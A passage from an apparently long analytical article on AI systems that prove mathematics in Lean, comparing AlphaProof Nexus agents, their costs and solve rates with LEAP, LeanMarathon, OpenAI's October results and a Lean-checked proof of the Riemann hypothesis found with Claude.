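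The average cost of a success varied widely between problems. It was less than $25 for every agent on 741(ii), but reached roughly $1,000 on 152 in the most expensive set-up. Costs also varied between attempts at the same problem, especially on 12(ii) and 152.

These figures leave out AlphaProof, which used about 27.5 TPU hours per problem, or $60. The team says that including it would not change the comparison beyond the margin of error. That is plausible for problems that cost several hundred dollars. But $60 is more than the Gemini calls cost on a problem as cheap as 741(ii), although AlphaProof may have used much less than its average there.

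The team also varied the number of provers in agent D. With only one prover, agent D did worse than agent A. A single prover has no others to share lemmas with, but the raters still add to the cost, and the selection rule may send the prover back to an older sketch instead of the one it has just improved. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the database helps only when it coordinates several provers. Versions with three or six provers were cheaper than the version with ten on the easier problems but did no better on the hardest ones.

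### Smaller models, and AlphaProof alone

In another experiment, the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in agent A with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A third set-up combined Gemini 3.0 Flash with AlphaProof. Each set-up had 100 runs per problem and a limit of 24 hours, and none solved any of the nine problems.

The shorter time limit probably doesn't explain this. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, all four agents solved problem 741(ii) on every attempt for a few dollars, yet 100 runs with each smaller model produced no proof. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than any of the additions to agent A.

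Gemini 3.0 Flash also ranks the sketches in agents C and D. Recognising a good plan may be easier than carrying it out, so a model that can't prove these theorems could still rank sketches usefully. But if it often ranked them badly, that would help explain why agent C did worse than agent A.

The researchers also ran AlphaProof's tree search without Gemini, for about 64 TPU hours per problem, and it solved none of the nine. This was more than twice the computing time AlphaProof used when it served as a tool, and would cost about $140 at the same rate. The researchers did not try AlphaProof's slower mode, which trains on variants of a single problem and might have solved some of the nine at a much higher cost.

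### Nine problems that agent D had already solved

The team chose the nine problems because agent D had solved them, so agent A could match agent D's total but not exceed it. The comparison left out the other 344 problems, so it doesn't show how many of those agent A would have solved.

Agent D solved problem 152 in the main search, but only once in ten attempts in the later test. Agent A solved it 80% of the time. Suppose the collection contained ten problems that were equally hard for agent D. If the main search was comparable to one attempt at each, it would solve about one of them. Agent A would solve about eight if it did as well on them as on 152. Nobody knows whether the other 344 problems include any like this, and one example is a weak basis for an estimate, but the main search could easily have missed problems that agent A could solve.

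Luck also affects the finding that agent A solved all nine. If each of its runs has a 1% chance of solving problem 125, then 100 runs will all fail about 37% of the time. If the experiment were repeated, agent A might well solve eight of the nine.

A fairer test would run both agents on all 353 problems, or on a random sample of them. Outsiders can't run agent D, but they could run agent A, at least approximately, because the team published the agent's full prompt and an outline of its program, and the other parts are Gemini, Lean and SafeVerify.

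The integer sequences allow a closer comparison. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested newer models on the same 492 conjectures that agent D had attempted. The models worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. Agent D had settled 44 (9%). Rechecking Claude's results with comparator, the checker from Lean's developers, reduced its total to 144.

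So a simple loop can do much better than agent D on problems that nobody selected for agent D's success. But the experiment changed the model as well as the agent, and the newer models may account for most of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February 2026, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May.

Adamczewski also kept the models the same and changed the agent. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, a more elaborate agent that could delegate work to subagents and keep a permanent memory solved no more of them than the simple loop. This is better evidence about agent design, although the elaborate agent was general-purpose and had neither evolutionary search nor AlphaProof.

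### What "a few hundred dollars" leaves out

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of solving an Erdős problem at a few hundred dollars. This covers only the successful attempt, not failed attempts at the same problem or the search through the 344 problems that stayed unsolved. The team acknowledges that finding the solvable problems took a significant amount of computing, but the May preprint gives no total.

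Because the published costs leave out failed attempts, they probably also understate agent D's advantage on problem 125 and agent A's on problem 152. An agent with a 50% solve rate fails once per success on average, and one with a 10% rate fails nine times. If each failed attempt cost $500, including failures would add $500 to the cost of each of agent D's successes on problem 125 and $4,500 to agent A's. On problem 152, it would add $4,500 for agent D and only $125 for agent A.

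The effect is much greater for the whole search. If agent D had spent an average of $300 on each of the 353 problems, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine results. The real figure could be higher, because a failed search can run until it uses up its budget, while a successful one stops early.

A later experiment with a fixed budget had similar results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, settled two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Including the cost of its 66 failed attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each result cost about $10,000. The conjectures were harder than most of those in AlphaProof Nexus's search, so the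 two figures shouldn't be compared too closely.

Adamczewski and Bloom also repeated some attempts with various budgets and settings. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. It settled two others in only one attempt out of three. With this much variation, it is risky to rank agents by ten attempts per problem.

The integer sequences were much cheaper. The AlphaProof Nexus team told Adamczewski that a solved conjecture cost about $10 on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. These figures again exclude failed attempts. In Adamczewski's own experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 also cost about $10 per solved conjecture. If all 345 of its failures had cost the full $50, the average including failures would have been about $127 per solved conjecture.

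### Why the simple agent did so well

Tsoukalas and colleagues think agent A succeeded because language models had improved a great deal since the planning stage and because compiler feedback keeps a model's reasoning accurate. They expect agent D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

The team's experiments support this explanation only indirectly. All four agents had compiler feedback, so comparing them can't show how much it contributed. The evidence that feedback helps comes mainly from studies such as Requena and colleagues' comparison of a model with and without it. The team also tested smaller models, but not an older model of similar size to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' failure therefore shows that a strong model is necessary, but not that the large models available when the team planned the search would have failed too.

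Moalla and colleagues provide more direct evidence about newer models. They ran their own simple agent, h1, on 100 problems from Formal Conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 of them with a limit of $25 per problem. Changing only the model, to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, let h1 solve the same number with a limit of less than $9 per problem.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 also did better for the money than agent D on the five open Erdős problems where agent D had beaten agent A. This suggests that agent D's advantage over agent A may come partly from weaknesses in agent A that are easy to fix. Unlike agent A, h1 can search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof, and it keeps its current file when the final check rejects it. Small differences like these can change which model does better. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in the loop that Requena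 and colleagues designed, but better in h1 on the same budget.

More money doesn't always allow a simple loop to catch up, however. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove better bounds on mathematical constants. The paper compares it with a basic agent that received only the results of each build and evaluation. On Korenblum's constant, from complex analysis, the basic agent was still behind after spending three times the budget. It kept adjusting its initial construction, while the full system found a new criterion in a single iteration. But that basic agent was cruder than agent A, because the model had no editing tool and every failed build used up a whole call.

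## How the design differs from the AlphaProof of 2024

In the AlphaProof of 2024, Gemini translated training problems into Lean, wrote variants of hard problems and guessed answers at the Olympiad. It took no part in the proof search, where a network trained specifically for Lean chose every step. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini runs the search, and AlphaProof is at most a tool it can call.

| | AlphaProof, 2024 | AlphaProof Nexus, 2026 |
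|---|---|---|
| Main model | Network with 3 billion parameters, trained for Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model |
| Unit of action | One tactic | An edit anywhere in the editable parts of a file |
| What the model reads | One goal and its hypotheses | The whole file with its notes; in agent D, also results from other sketches |
| Source of strategy | Patterns learned from Mathlib and from its own proofs | Reasoning in words |
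| Measure of partial progress | Estimated number of tactics still needed | Compiler messages; in agent D, also AlphaProof's results and ranked sketches |
| How a problem breaks up | A tactic leaves several goals | Gemini writes lemmas and intermediate claims |
| What improves during an attempt | The search tree; in test-time training, also the network's weights | The file and its notes; in agent D, also the database and the goal cache |
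| Final verdict | Lean, with a check of the axioms | Lean, with SafeVerify |

### Tactics and edits

A single tactic can contain the main idea of a proof. Hubert and colleagues illustrate their system with `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. That prime must be larger than *n*, so this one line is most of a proof that there are infinitely many primes. AlphaProof's format therefore allowed original ideas, but the network had to produce each tactic directly from the goal, without first working out in words why it might help.

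Gemini can reason at length before it edits, and it can revise an early decision without losing all the later work. If the end of a proof shows that a lemma needs another hypothesis, Gemini can change the lemma and adjust the lines that use it. AlphaProof had to return to the step that introduced the lemma and start a new branch from there.

Lean checked every tactic before it entered AlphaProof's search tree, so each position in the tree was a valid partial proof. Because Gemini can edit its file freely, the file may fail to compile for many edits in a row, and a change in one place can break a proof somewhere else.

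AlphaProof also had a more definite measure of progress, because it estimated how many tactics a proof still needed. Agent A has only Lean's messages about failed lines and remaining goals. Agent D's ratings partly make up for this, but they compare sketches only with each other, so the best sketch in the database can still be hopeless.

### One lemma, two approaches

The proof for Erdős problem 125 needs powers of 3 and 4 that are as close together as one likes. The following is an invented illustration of how each system might approach that lemma, not a record of a run. In Lean, the lemma could look like this:

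```lean
lemma powers_close (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ k m : ℕ, 0 < k ∧ 0 < m ∧
      |(3 : ℝ) ^ k / 4 ^ m - 1| < ε := by
  sorry
```

It claims that for any positive ε, the ratio of some power of 3 to some power of 4 is within ε of 1.

The AlphaProof of 2024 would start from this goal and generate six tactics. One of them might propose *k* = 5 and *m* = 4. The ratio would then be 243/256, about 5% below 1, so the remaining goal is false when ε is 0.01. Lean would still accept the tactic, because naming candidates is a valid step. The network should predict a poor value for the new position, and the search would try something else.

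A better tactic would apply Dirichlet's approximation theorem, which is in Mathlib, to ln 4/ln 3. The rest of the proof would then be fairly routine work with logarithms. If none of the six tactics led toward this step, the search could spend a long time on bad branches, because it generated more tactics only at positions it had visited many times.

If the search failed, AlphaProof could use test-time training. Gemini would write variants of the lemma, perhaps with ε fixed at 0.1 or 0.01. AlphaProof could prove the first with 3⁵ and 4⁴, and the second with 3⁵³ and 4⁴². But no single pair works for every ε, so training on these proofs would teach the network the wrong method. A variant about multiples of ln 3 and ln 4 would help more, because its proof needs Dirichlet's theorem. After training on that proof, the network would be more likely to suggest the theorem for the original goal.

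In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini would begin with a plan in words: make *k* · ln 3 and *m* · ln 4 nearly equal, then turn the small difference between them into a ratio near 1. Its sketch might replace the `sorry` with this:

```lean
  have logs_close : ∀ δ : ℝ, 0 < δ →
      ∃ k m : ℕ, 0 < k ∧ 0 < m ∧
        |k * Real.log 3 - m * Real.log 4| < δ := by sorry
  have exp_close : ∃ δ : ℝ, 0 < δ ∧
      ∀ t : ℝ, |t| < δ → |Real.exp t - 1| < ε := by sorry
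  obtain ⟨δ, hδ, hexp⟩ := exp_close
  obtain ⟨k, m, hk, hm, hlog⟩ := logs_close δ hδ
  have ratio : (3 : ℝ) ^ k / 4 ^ m =
      Real.exp (k * Real.log 3 - m * Real.log 4) := by sorry
  exact ⟨k, m, hk, hm, by rw [ratio]; exact hexp _ hlog⟩
```

The three gaps correspond to the parts of the plan. `logs_close` makes the logarithms nearly equal, `exp_close` uses the fact that *e* to a small power is close to 1, and `ratio` connects the two. In agent D, AlphaProof might prove `exp_close` and `ratio` but run out of simulations on `logs_close`. Gemini could fill that gap itself with Dirichlet's theorem. One version of the theorem holds for any real number, so Gemini wouldn't have to prove that ln 4/ln 3 is irrational. In agent A, Gemini would have to fill all three gaps.

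Gemini can also correct the lemma, because it wrote the lemma as a step towards the main theorem. Suppose the first version left out the conditions that *k* and *m* are positive. AlphaProof could prove it immediately with *k* = *m* = 0, since 3⁰ and 4⁰ are both 1. The result would be true but useless, and Gemini would have to detect this when it could not complete the main proof. The AlphaProof of 2024, given the faulty lemma as its target, would have proved it as written.

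AlphaProof Nexus doesn't change Gemini's weights while it works on a proof. It records information about the lemma in the file, where a mathematician can read it, while AlphaProof's test-time training stores such information in the weights of a network. Neither method makes the system better at unrelated problems, because test-time training specializes the network for its target problems and AlphaProof Nexus starts the next theorem with the same Gemini and a new file.

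### What the two systems have in common

In both systems, a proof counts only if Lean accepts it, and a faulty problem statement can make a valid proof worthless. When a tactic left several goals, AlphaProof worked on one at a time and temporarily closed the others with a private placeholder called `internalSorry`. Gemini's sketches similarly use the ordinary `sorry` to fill gaps.

Despite the name AlphaProof Nexus, agents A and C don't contain AlphaProof. Agents B and D call it in its low-compute search mode, without test-time training, so its weights don't change while it works on proof goals from Gemini.

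An agent that does no training of its own may still depend on reinforcement learning, through the language model it uses. Reinforcement learning produced AlphaProof's network, and developers also use it to train general models. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that more reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning.

### From specialized provers to general models

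Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute agent A's success partly to better language models. That success could support the claim that a general model can replace a prover trained for Lean, and the separate claim that a simple loop can replace an elaborate search.

The first claim has support from LEAP, a system that researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, built entirely from general models. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved all nine Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, starting from the Lean statements and without AlphaProof. The system also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. On 60 Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had translated by hand, it solved 70%, compared with 48% for Aristotle, which has specially trained components, and 5% for specialized prover models used without such a system.

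Without feedback, Gemini solved none of the Putnam problems in 128 separate attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for Lean, also solved none. On the Olympiad-style problems, Gemini solved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half within 128 attempts. Giving it a correct proof in ordinary language didn't raise either figure. Kung and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was writing valid Lean rather than finding the mathematics. AlphaProof learned to write valid Lean through training, whereas a general model can make up for much of its weakness by correcting its errors in a loop.

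But LEAP is poor evidence for the second claim because it is not a simple loop. It keeps a graph in which a goal can have several alternative plans, and each plan requires proofs of all its lemmas. AlphaProof's search tree has a similar structure, with the goals that tactics leave in place of lemmas. Once a lemma is proved, every plan that needs it can use it, which worked better than a tree without shared lemmas. Another language model call reviews each proposed plan and rejects those whose lemmas are irrelevant or no easier than the original goal.

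The case for general models is therefore stronger than the case for simple loops, but it still has limits. The smaller Gemini models failed in agent A, so being general is not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer and much larger than AlphaProof, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of generality. LEAP was tested on the same nine problems as agent A, all of which agent D had already shown to be solvable.

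### What a test at equal compute would need

AlphaProof's failure on the nine problems when it ran alone doesn't settle the question either, because that run used only tree search. At the TPU price that Tsoukalas and colleagues used, about $52 a day, AlphaProof's published settings would cost roughly this much per problem:

| Setting | TPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer search on the 2025 benchmarks | 12 hours | $26 |
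| Search alone on the nine Erdős problems | 64 hours | $140 |
| Shorter test-time training | 50 days | $2,600 |
| Full test-time training | 500 days | $26,000 |

A budget of $300, typical of a successful Erdős attempt, would buy just under six days of compute, or about a ninth of AlphaProof's shorter test-time training. Comparing the systems at $300 per problem would practically exclude AlphaProof's strongest mode, while $26,000 would let agent A make dozens of long attempts. The two systems should be compared at several budgets, because which one does better may depend on the budget. The costs should include failed attempts.

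The cost comparison also depends on how training is counted. AlphaProof's main training and the translation of its problems took about 180,000 TPU days, which would cost around $9.4 million at the same price. That adds almost $27,000 per problem if spread over 353 problems, but less than $10 if spread over a million. The cost of training Gemini is spread over its many other uses, and the price of each call may recover some of it.

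*FrontierMath Erdős* is a partial guide to choosing the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems, the budget and the agent in advance, ran everything without human guidance and reported every result. They designed the benchmark partly in response to Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. But their 68 conjectures are too hard for comparing designs, because four of the five models they tested solved none. A useful set would also include easier conjectures, and no system should have helped to select them. The nine Erdős problems are no longer suitable for newer models, which may have seen the published proofs in training.

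Even then, the test would only show which complete system gives better value. To find out whether training for Lean still helps, researchers would have to train one of two copies of the same general model further on Lean proofs, then run both in the same loop. The copy without the further training should get extra attempts worth as much as that training.

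## Searching in Lean or proving in prose first: June to December 2026

AlphaProof Nexus searches for a proof in a Lean file, and Lean checks every edit. A system can instead work out the proof in prose and then translate it into Lean. The largest AI results of autumn 2026 seem to have started as prose proofs, so the success of AlphaProof Nexus doesn't show that searching in Lean is the better method.

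The approaches overlap, since Gemini also reasons in words before it edits a file. The difference is that AlphaProof Nexus usually makes one small edit before Lean checks its work, while a system that works in prose may write an entire paper first.

### The case for each approach

Early checks keep errors from spreading. Suppose a proof depends on 100 lemmas and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 100 lemmas are right only about 37% of the time. A system that checks each lemma before moving on can repair a mistake at once. If a mistake in lemma 12 is found only after the proof is finished, many of the 88 lemmas after it may be useless.

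A Lean sketch also marks gaps that prose can hide. On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole proof rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. In a Lean sketch, that step would have been an open `sorry`. Somebody would still have had to recognise how hard the step was, since a sketch can put a whole problem into one lemma, as some of AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts did.

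The best argument for proving in prose first is that language models are much better at writing proofs in prose than in Lean. Kung and colleagues report results on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs 55.2% on the easier half and 17.6% on the harder half, with one attempt per problem. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing Lean without feedback, succeeded in 4.6% of its attempts on the easier half and 0.2% on the harder half. The experts' marks probably include partial credit, while a Lean proof either passes or fails, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

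A prose proof also depends less on Mathlib, because a writer can cite published theorems that nobody has proved in Lean. Someone who tries five approaches in prose has to translate only the one that works into Lean.

Translation can still be a huge job. Anthropic's Lean version of the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes on Xena that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

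Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Mathlib lacks most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, so the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A system that starts in prose can put off the problem of missing definitions, but must solve it before it can produce a Lean proof.

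### LEAP: a little prose, then a little Lean

LEAP, the Google system from June 2026 that uses only general language models, alternates between prose and Lean. Several Google DeepMind researchers worked on it, including Edward Lockhart, who also worked on AlphaProof.

For each goal, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a proof in words, translates it into Lean and revises it using the compiler's errors. If this fails, Gemini drafts a plan in words that introduces new lemmas. It turns the plan into a Lean sketch in which only those lemmas may contain `sorry`, so Lean can check that they imply the goal. In a separate call, Gemini judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. If they do, LEAP adds them to its graph of goals and tries to prove each one in the same way. If a plan fails, LEAP goes back and tries another.

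Gemini has access to the lemmas already in the graph when it makes a new plan. It can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but a later one might. The goal cache in AlphaProof Nexus is more limited because it helps only when two sketches contain exactly the same goal.

Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with several other set-ups on Lean-IMO-Bench:

| Set-up | Easier half | Harder half |
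|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70%. Kung and colleagues describe this as an improvement from under 10%, which is consistent with the success rate of Gemini's individual attempts, about 2.4%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of the 128 attempts succeeds, Gemini's baseline is 11.7%.

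Sharing lemmas accounted for eight of the 42 solutions. Numina-Lean-Agent, running on Gemini alone, solved only 20 problems, so the design of the system around a model can matter a great deal. The comparison may be a little unfair to Numina-Lean-Agent, though, because Kung and colleagues had to adapt it to work with one model.

Another experiment on the easier half tested whether feedback helped. One attempt by Gemini with up to 20 rounds of revision solved 36.6% of the problems, compared with 20% for 128 attempts without revision. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically for Lean, did worse with revision, solving 6.6% compared with 10% without it, apparently because it couldn't make good use of the errors.

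LEAP solved the Putnam problem that took it longest within two runs, but without the check on new lemmas it failed in all eight. In one failure, Gemini replaced some terms with their definitions and then changed them back, which produced a "new" lemma identical to a goal two levels above it. LEAP repeated this step until its budget ran out. A single problem is weak evidence, but the failure closely resembles the sketches that agent D's raters are supposed to penalise.

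Kung and colleagues' main experiments don't include a version of LEAP without the prose steps, so they can't show how much those steps help. Results on the nine Erdős problems don't show this either, because both LEAP and AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent solved all of them.

LEAP can also start from a finished argument. Kung and colleagues gave it a roughly 20-page prose argument for part of a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, about splitting a network into three tours that each visit every point. LEAP turned the argument into more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

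### LeanMarathon: translating a whole paper

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of translation. The system starts with a research paper and a reference statement of each main theorem, which researchers supply. It then writes those theorems in Lean and tries to prove them, along with every result they depend on.

On a long job, an agent may change a definition to fix one proof and break another a thousand lines away. It may also misstate a lemma and spend hours proving things that no longer lead to the theorem. LeanMarathon limits this damage by dividing the work among four kinds of agent:

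| Agent | Task | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | States the main theorems in Lean and divides the paper's argument into lemmas | Writes the whole outline, without proofs |
| Target-Reviewer | Checks the Lean version of each main theorem against its reference statement | Nothing |
| Worker | Proves one lemma, or reports why it should wait | That lemma's proof and explanation, and a small area around it |
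| Refiner | Repairs faults that affect several lemmas | One connected group of lemmas |

The outline is a Lean file in which every lemma also has an explanation in ordinary language. A lemma without a proof can name the lemmas it will rely on. For the earlier example about *n*³ − *n*, an entry might include this:

```lean
lemma six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  sorry_using [two_dvd, three_dvd]
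```

The prose beside this code would have to cite the same two lemmas. Software compares the citations with the dependencies in the Lean code and rejects any change after which they no longer match. Many workers run at the same time, starting with lemmas that depend on nothing unproved and moving up towards the main theorems.

Comparing citations partly addresses Bastounis and colleagues' complaint that AI can alter an argument during translation until it compiles. The software detects when a Lean proof stops using a lemma that the prose cites, but not when the proof makes a different argument using the same lemmas.

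In three runs on two papers about four Erdős problems, LeanMarathon proved all seven target theorems and the lemmas they needed, a total of 258 lemmas and theorems with no `sorry` left. A commercial prover, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Two papers are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues aim only at mathematics for which the existing Lean library is sufficient. Still, the result suggests that careful organisation can make it practical to find a proof in prose and check it later.

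### OpenAI's release of October

On 6 October, two days before *Science* published the AlphaProof Nexus paper, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of results from an unreleased model. Most came from one prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts problems rather than papers. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. It listed 63% of the 372 (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 2.5% of its Erdős problems and 9% of its integer-sequence conjectures. Nobody has tested both systems on the same list, so the percentages are weak evidence of which is better, but OpenAI's results covered far more of mathematics.

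Each success may have cost a similar amount. The OpenAI results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Like the figure of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem, this estimate excludes the problems the model failed to solve.

Only 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof, so OpenAI's model evidently didn't need one to reach a result. It is harder to tell whether the model used Lean along the way, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that for an earlier OpenAI release, the system generated the arguments, and humans helped to write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean. The October results were probably produced in the same order, with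 Lean used mainly for checking.

Working in prose let OpenAI publish results before anyone had finished translating them into Lean, but it also allowed errors into the published proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

Some of the Lean files also prove less than the papers. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, in all dimensions. Buzzard points out on Xena that the paper's main Lean theorem is only its Corollary 5.4. He considers the corollary impressive in itself, but readers have to judge the full result from the prose. AlphaProof Nexus cannot leave this kind of gap between prose and Lean, because it has no result until the Lean proof is complete.

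OpenAI's Lean proofs also differ from human ones. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared their proofs with those in Mathlib. An intermediate claim shortens a proof only if the proof uses it often enough. For example, the proof of `le_next` uses the helper lemma `self_le_next` once, so inserting the lemma's short proof directly would save space. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

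Aryal also measured how much repetition the proofs avoid. Suppose the same 20-line calculation occurs five times. Writing it out each time takes 100 lines, while proving it once and citing it five times takes about 25, a possible saving of 75 lines. OpenAI's proofs made 31% of the savings available to them, and Mathlib's made 73%. Part of the gap comes from automatic tactics, which generate long proof terms. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%.

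A short proof isn't always easier to read, and an intermediate claim can help a reader follow the argument even if it saves no space. Mathlib's contributors also have reason to state reusable lemmas, because other people will build on them. The measurements don't show whether translation from prose caused the difference.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some easily described ones. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

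*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which suggests that the discovery came through discussion between him and Claude. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem, though he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as *x*⁵ vanishes five times over at zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry certain highly symmetric functions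 from one group to another. Claude also suggested the chain's length, about the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof studies.

Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which implies that Lean came second. He doesn't say so directly in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, and some details may have been worked out in Lean first. The process was also very different from OpenAI's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes, writing in *Quanta Magazine*, contrasts months of expert guidance with results that came mostly from single prompts.

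Lean probably played little part in the discovery, but Alpöge published the proof only in Lean. A prose version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages, and he decided not to release it. The Lean archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. According to Maier, it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, almost four times as many theorems as Mathlib had in May 2025.

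Judging by those numbers, a search in Lean from the start would have been difficult. The proof draws on a wide range of modern number theory, and the archive depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to include proofs of everything else it uses. An agent like those in AlphaProof Nexus would have had to build much of this material before it could tell whether the main idea worked. Alpöge and Claude could test the idea in prose before building that material.

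The statement was much easier to review than the proof. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, whereas the classification of finite simple groups requires reviewers to trust thousands of lines of new definitions. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the archive, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved to reject every invalid proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

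The machine checks were quick for a proof of this size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the entire exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Torres notes that, without a prose paper, there was no risk of the Lean proof failing to match a written argument.

### A checked proof that nobody understands

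A few days after the release, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the proof. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people understood them. He placed a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow as the best understood and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, as the least understood.

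This concern is milder for the AlphaProof Nexus proofs, which are short enough for mathematicians on the team to rewrite in prose. The team's collaborators found even unfinished sketches useful because Lean had isolated the unresolved steps. Johannes Schmitt instead questioned how much some of the results in the *Science* paper added to known mathematics. A proof that is easy to explain may settle a question that few people had asked, while the Riemann proof addresses a well-known question but is hard to explain.

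In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. He thinks the most valuable step is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He also called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones.

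That work began almost immediately for the Riemann hypothesis. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof with links to the Lean code. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust.

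Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a longer guide. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the 265-page second draft. The draft presents the argument in the style of classical number theory and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow how the assumptions lead to the result, but for now they have to rely on the Lean proof for the result itself.

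Axiom began using the method before it was fully explained, and within ten days had extended it in Lean to whole families of number fields, which are enlarged versions of the rational numbers. The extension still depends on three published theorems that Axiom's Lean proof assumes without proving, though a prose paper would only have needed to cite them.
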